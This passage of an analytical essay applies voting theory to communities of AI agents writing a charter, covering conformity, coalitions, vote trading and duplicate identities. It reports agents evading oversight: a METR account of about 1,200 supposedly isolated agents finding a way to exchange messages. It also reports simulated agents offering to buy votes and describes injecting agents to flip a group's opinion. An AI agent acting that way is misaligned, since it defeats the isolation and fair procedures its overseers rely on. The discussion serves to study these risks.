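The procedure may have hidden some dissent. A proposer's support counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six other agents backed it, and the opposition of agents who arrived later may not have been recorded. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal suggests that voting usually stopped around that point. But if every proposal had one opponent and the agents voted in random order, the opponent would have voted in time on two-thirds of the proposals, and about 10 percent of the votes would have been against, not 2 percent. Early closing can therefore explain the low share of votes against only if opponents tended to vote late or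 stay away.

Agents that run on the same model don't always agree. In the town where all ten agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, between 55 and 85 percent of votes were in favour. The GPT-5-mini agents died out without casting a vote. The mixed town voted most often and had more dissent than the Claude town. Its support was near or below 55 percent, although Akkil and colleagues put it above 55 percent in a shorter account.

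The mixed town had three agents running Grok, three running Gemini, two running Claude and two running GPT-5-mini. With all ten alive, a proposal needed seven votes, so it needed support from agents on at least three models. Differences between the models may explain the dissent, but this town also had arson, theft and the deaths of seven agents, which gave the survivors more to disagree about. The figures come from one run of each town, using cheaper models than the developers' best.

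### Agreement that nobody asked for

Some of the support in yes-or-no votes may come from the wording of the ballot. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that models chose an option named "yes" much more often than one named "no", even when the names had no meaning. A community could reduce this effect by asking agents to choose between the old and new texts under neutral labels and swapping the labels at random.

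In their main experiment, the researchers used such labels to study how agents influence one another. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The software then picked agents at random, one at a time, showed each a list of the others' current choices and asked which option it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for agreeing.

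Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority. Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β measures the pull of the majority. If 60 of 100 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then chooses that option 60 percent of the time, and one with β = 3.5 chooses it 80 percent of the time.

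A group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models β falls as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the limit rose with capability, so current models may agree in larger groups.

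The original experiment used a meaningless choice, on which agreement is harmless. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated it with 100 pairs of real opinions and nine models. They added a term h for the model's own leaning, so the probability becomes ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

When the majority influences agents strongly enough, a group can get stuck on the option its members lean against. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, each agent in an evenly split group chooses the first option 69 percent of the time. But if nearly everyone starts on the second option, the formula predicts that about 94 percent will stay there for a long time.

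De Marzo and colleagues observed this with 50 agents built on Gemma 3 27B. When the agents started evenly split, they always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 started in favour of "biological sex classification", almost every run ended with that option ahead. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the model's leaning was so strong that the option it favoured won from any starting split.

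Outsiders can also change a group's view. When the researchers temporarily added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification, the original 50 adopted that view and kept it after the newcomers left. The paper describes the number of agents needed for such an attack as small, though 35 is 70% of the original group's size. An operator that can copy agents may still be able to add that many easily.

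An agent that votes with the majority isn't necessarily manipulating the vote. Its ballot is sincere if the other agents' choices have changed its own ranking of the options. Otherwise the ballot is insincere, but it may gain the agent nothing. The theorem therefore explains little about conformity. If agents voted secretly and at the same time, their prompts would no longer list the other agents' votes, but they could still learn during the debate which side is ahead.

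### Coalitions

Two agents who cooperate can still manipulate a strategy-proof rule. In the earlier charter example, three agents vote on paragraphs p, q and r. Agent 1 dislikes p, agent 2 dislikes q and agent 3 dislikes r. Each agent values the paragraph it dislikes at −3 points and the other two at 1 point each. Sincere majority votes adopt all three paragraphs, although every agent would prefer an empty charter.

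Agents 1 and 2 can do better by trading votes, with agent 1 voting against q and agent 2 against p.

| | Adopted | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vote sincerely | p, q, r | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Agents 1 and 2 trade votes | r | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Agent 1 breaks the deal | q, r | 2 | −2 | −2 |

As the last row shows, agent 1 does even better if it breaks its promise. Under any strategy-proof rule, a coalition member never does worse by returning to its sincere ballot while the others keep to the plan. Coalitions that try to manipulate such rules therefore need trust or a way to enforce the deal, and secret ballots make enforcement harder.

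Separate agents may find it difficult to keep such a bargain. In the *Emergence World* town that ran on Grok, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. Akkil and colleagues checked the records of all five towns and could confirm only two deals, and in one the recipient returned the payment. Copies that work for one operator don't have this problem, since the operator can instruct all of them to keep the bargain.

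Agents may also cooperate without instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. The agents weren't voting, so the incident shows only that agents can coordinate without being told to. Still, a community shouldn't assume that its agents can't communicate just because it gave them no channel.

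In *An Impossibility Result for Strongly Group-Strategyproof Multi-Winner Approval-Based Voting*, Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues distinguish two standards for resisting coalitions. A rule is weakly group-strategy-proof if no coalition can change its ballots so that every member gains. It is strongly group-strategy-proof if no coalition can make one member better off without making another member worse off. The strong standard also rules out favours, in which an agent votes falsely to help another without becoming worse off itself.

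The median rule meets both standards when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. If the agents' ideal limits are 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5. To raise it, a coalition needs an agent whose ideal is 5 or less to report a number above 5, and that agent would be worse off. The same argument applies to lowering it.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that rules for approval ballots usually cannot be strongly group-strategy-proof if they respect unanimity. Suppose a charter must contain exactly k of m proposed paragraphs. Each agent approves any number of them and prefers charters that differ from its approved set by fewer paragraphs. Choosing the k paragraphs with the most approvals, with a suitable rule for ties, is strategy-proof against single agents. But if k is at most m − 2 and there are at least 3(m − k) agents, no strongly group-strategy-proof rule respects unanimity.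 A rule respects unanimity here if it adopts a set of k paragraphs whenever every agent approves exactly that set. The impossibility applies, for example, when six agents choose three paragraphs out of five.

Unlike the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this result also applies when one agent is a dictator. Suppose the charter has room for one of three paragraphs and agent 1 decides alone. It approves both p and q, and the software breaks the tie by choosing p. If agent 2 approves only q, agent 1 can help it by voting for q alone, and is no worse off itself. A dictator with a strict ranking could not do this, because any outcome other than its favourite would make it worse off.

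The proof replaces each voter in a ranked election with several approval voters. A voter with the ranking A>B>C becomes two agents, one approving A and the other approving A and B. All the agents also approve k − 1 extra paragraphs, which fill all but one of the k places. If the original voter could gain from a false ranking, at least one of its two agents would gain and neither would lose, so the pair could manipulate the rule together. A strongly group-strategy-proof rule must therefore fill the last place by a strategy-proof rule for rankings. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule has a dictator, and Caragiannis and colleagues derive a contradiction from this.

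The result covers documents with a fixed number of places, such as a list of five principles, but most constitutions have no fixed length. It also uses a demanding standard, and weakly group-strategy-proof rules do exist. Those rules may be enough for agents that cooperate only when they each gain from it, but copies serving the same principal have good reason to help each other even when the helper gains nothing.

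### Extra identities

An agent that can copy itself may be able to change the result without allies. Under the median rule with ideal limits of 2, 5 and 9, agent 3 can add two copies that also report 9. The five reports are then 2, 5, 9, 9 and 9, and the limit rises from 5 to 9. Every ballot is sincere, so a rule that guarantees honest ballots does not prevent this. The measure that compares a lie with extra copies of a sincere ballot uses those copies as a benchmark, but here the agent uses them to change the result.

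A rule is false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting additional ballots under other names, whether or not those ballots match its own ranking. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) shows that only one kind of rule, a lottery, has this property, never rewards a voter for staying away, and treats all voters and all options alike. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every ballot prefers, or tosses a coin if the ballots disagree.

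Votes have almost no effect on the outcome of such a rule. Even the most responsive version, which always draws a pair of drafts, selects a draft that all agents rank first only if that draft is in the pair. The probability of this is 2/3 with three drafts and 1/512 with 1,024. If 99 agents rank three drafts A>B>C and one ranks them C>B>A, the agents disagree on every pair, so each draft wins with probability 1/3.

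*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) gives a short argument that, under a rule with both properties, the result depends only on which rankings appear on the ballots and not on how many agents hold them. Suppose an agent adds an exact copy of its ballot and the result changes. If the agent gains, the rule isn't false-name-proof. If it loses, a real voter with the same ranking would have done better to stay away, so the rule violates participation. The copy therefore can't change the result. This means a vote of 99 to 1 has the same result as a vote of 1 to 1, which a rule that treats both sides alike can decide only by chance.

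The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also limits deterministic rules that treat voters alike. If adding a false ballot to a sincere one never helps an agent, and withdrawing the sincere one afterwards never helps either, then replacing the sincere ballot with the false one can't help. Fioravanti and Massó (2023) use this reasoning in *False-name-proof and Strategy-proof Voting Rules under Separable Preferences* to show that a rule meeting both conditions must be strategy-proof. Since the rule treats all voters alike, it can't have a dictator, so by the theorem at most two drafts can ever win if agents may hold any ranking.

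Restricting preferences helps less against extra copies than against ballots that misreport preferences. For separate votes on paragraphs, Fioravanti and Massó proved that if preferences are separable and every combination of paragraphs is attainable, a rule that is both strategy-proof and false-name-proof must adopt each paragraph either whenever at least one agent supports it or only when all agents do. Extra copies make no difference because a single agent can already add the paragraph in the first case or keep it out in the second.

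For votes on a single number, they report a result by Todo and colleagues that leads to the cautious version of the median rule, in which the designers put all their fixed ballots at one point. If that point is the current limit, any one agent can again block a change.

Charging for votes can make a more responsive rule possible. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) studied votes between two options in which each extra ballot has a cost. They found that under the best false-name-proof rule, the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But if voters can share the cost of extra ballots, the best rule that resists this kind of cooperation picks the majority's choice with relatively low probability, even when there are many voters. A fee that deters one agent may also fail to deter a coalition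 or a principal with a large budget.

### Who counts as a voter

The alternative to a false-name-proof rule is to decide who gets a vote and check identities. Suppose six principals run ten agents on three models, X, Y and Z.

| Principal | Number of agents | Model | Favourite draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | X | A |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 each | X | B |
| 5 | 1 | Y | C |
| 6 | 1 | Z | C |

If each agent has one vote, A wins under the plurality rule with five votes to B's three and C's two. If each principal has one vote, B wins with three votes to C's two and A's one. If each model has one vote, cast for the option that a majority of its agents prefer, model X votes for A while Y and Z vote for C, so C wins. The preferences and the plurality rule are the same in all three cases.

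One vote per agent is the easiest rule to administer, but it rewards principals for running more agents. Suppose amendments need 70 percent approval and principal 1 runs five of the ten agents. Those five can block any change but can't pass one alone. If principal 1 added seven more copies, it would have 12 of 17 votes, or 70.6 percent, and could rewrite the charter without anyone else's support. A threshold chosen to stop cycles among independent voters can't prevent a principal from gaining control in this way.

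Controlling admission offers some protection. In *Emergence World*, new agents could join only if a proposal to create them passed. The constitution allowed agents to "fork" into several versions and made each version responsible for earlier actions, but it didn't specify whether each would have a vote.

Such a rule gives existing voters power over who joins them, and they may have mixed motives. The survivors in the mixed town approved a new member and wrote it a welcome letter, but the agent never appeared. If the 70 percent rule counts only living agents, three survivors must all agree to pass a proposal, but four agents would also need only three votes, so the newcomer's arrival would have ended each survivor's veto.

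Giving each principal one vote removes the gain from running copies and turns a coalition of one principal's agents into a single voter. The community then has to verify the principals, who might register under several names or through several companies. Agents without a principal, like the characters in most of the simulations, would lose their vote. Developers also keep much of their influence if many principals give vague instructions to agents built on the same model.

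One vote per model limits that influence and could stop the most widely used model from filling the constitution with the clauses its family tends to favour. But in the example it also leaves principals 2, 3 and 4 without a vote, only because they chose the same model as principal 1. The community would also have to decide whether a retrained version of X is a new model, and a developer could gain votes by releasing many slightly different versions.

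The theorem applies under all of these choices if three or more drafts can win and the voters may rank them in any order. The choice does affect whether there is a dictator. If all ten agents ran on model X, one vote per model would leave a single voter, which would be a dictator in the theorem's sense. Plurality rule with one vote per agent has no dictator, but it would produce the same charter if the ten agents shared one ranking.
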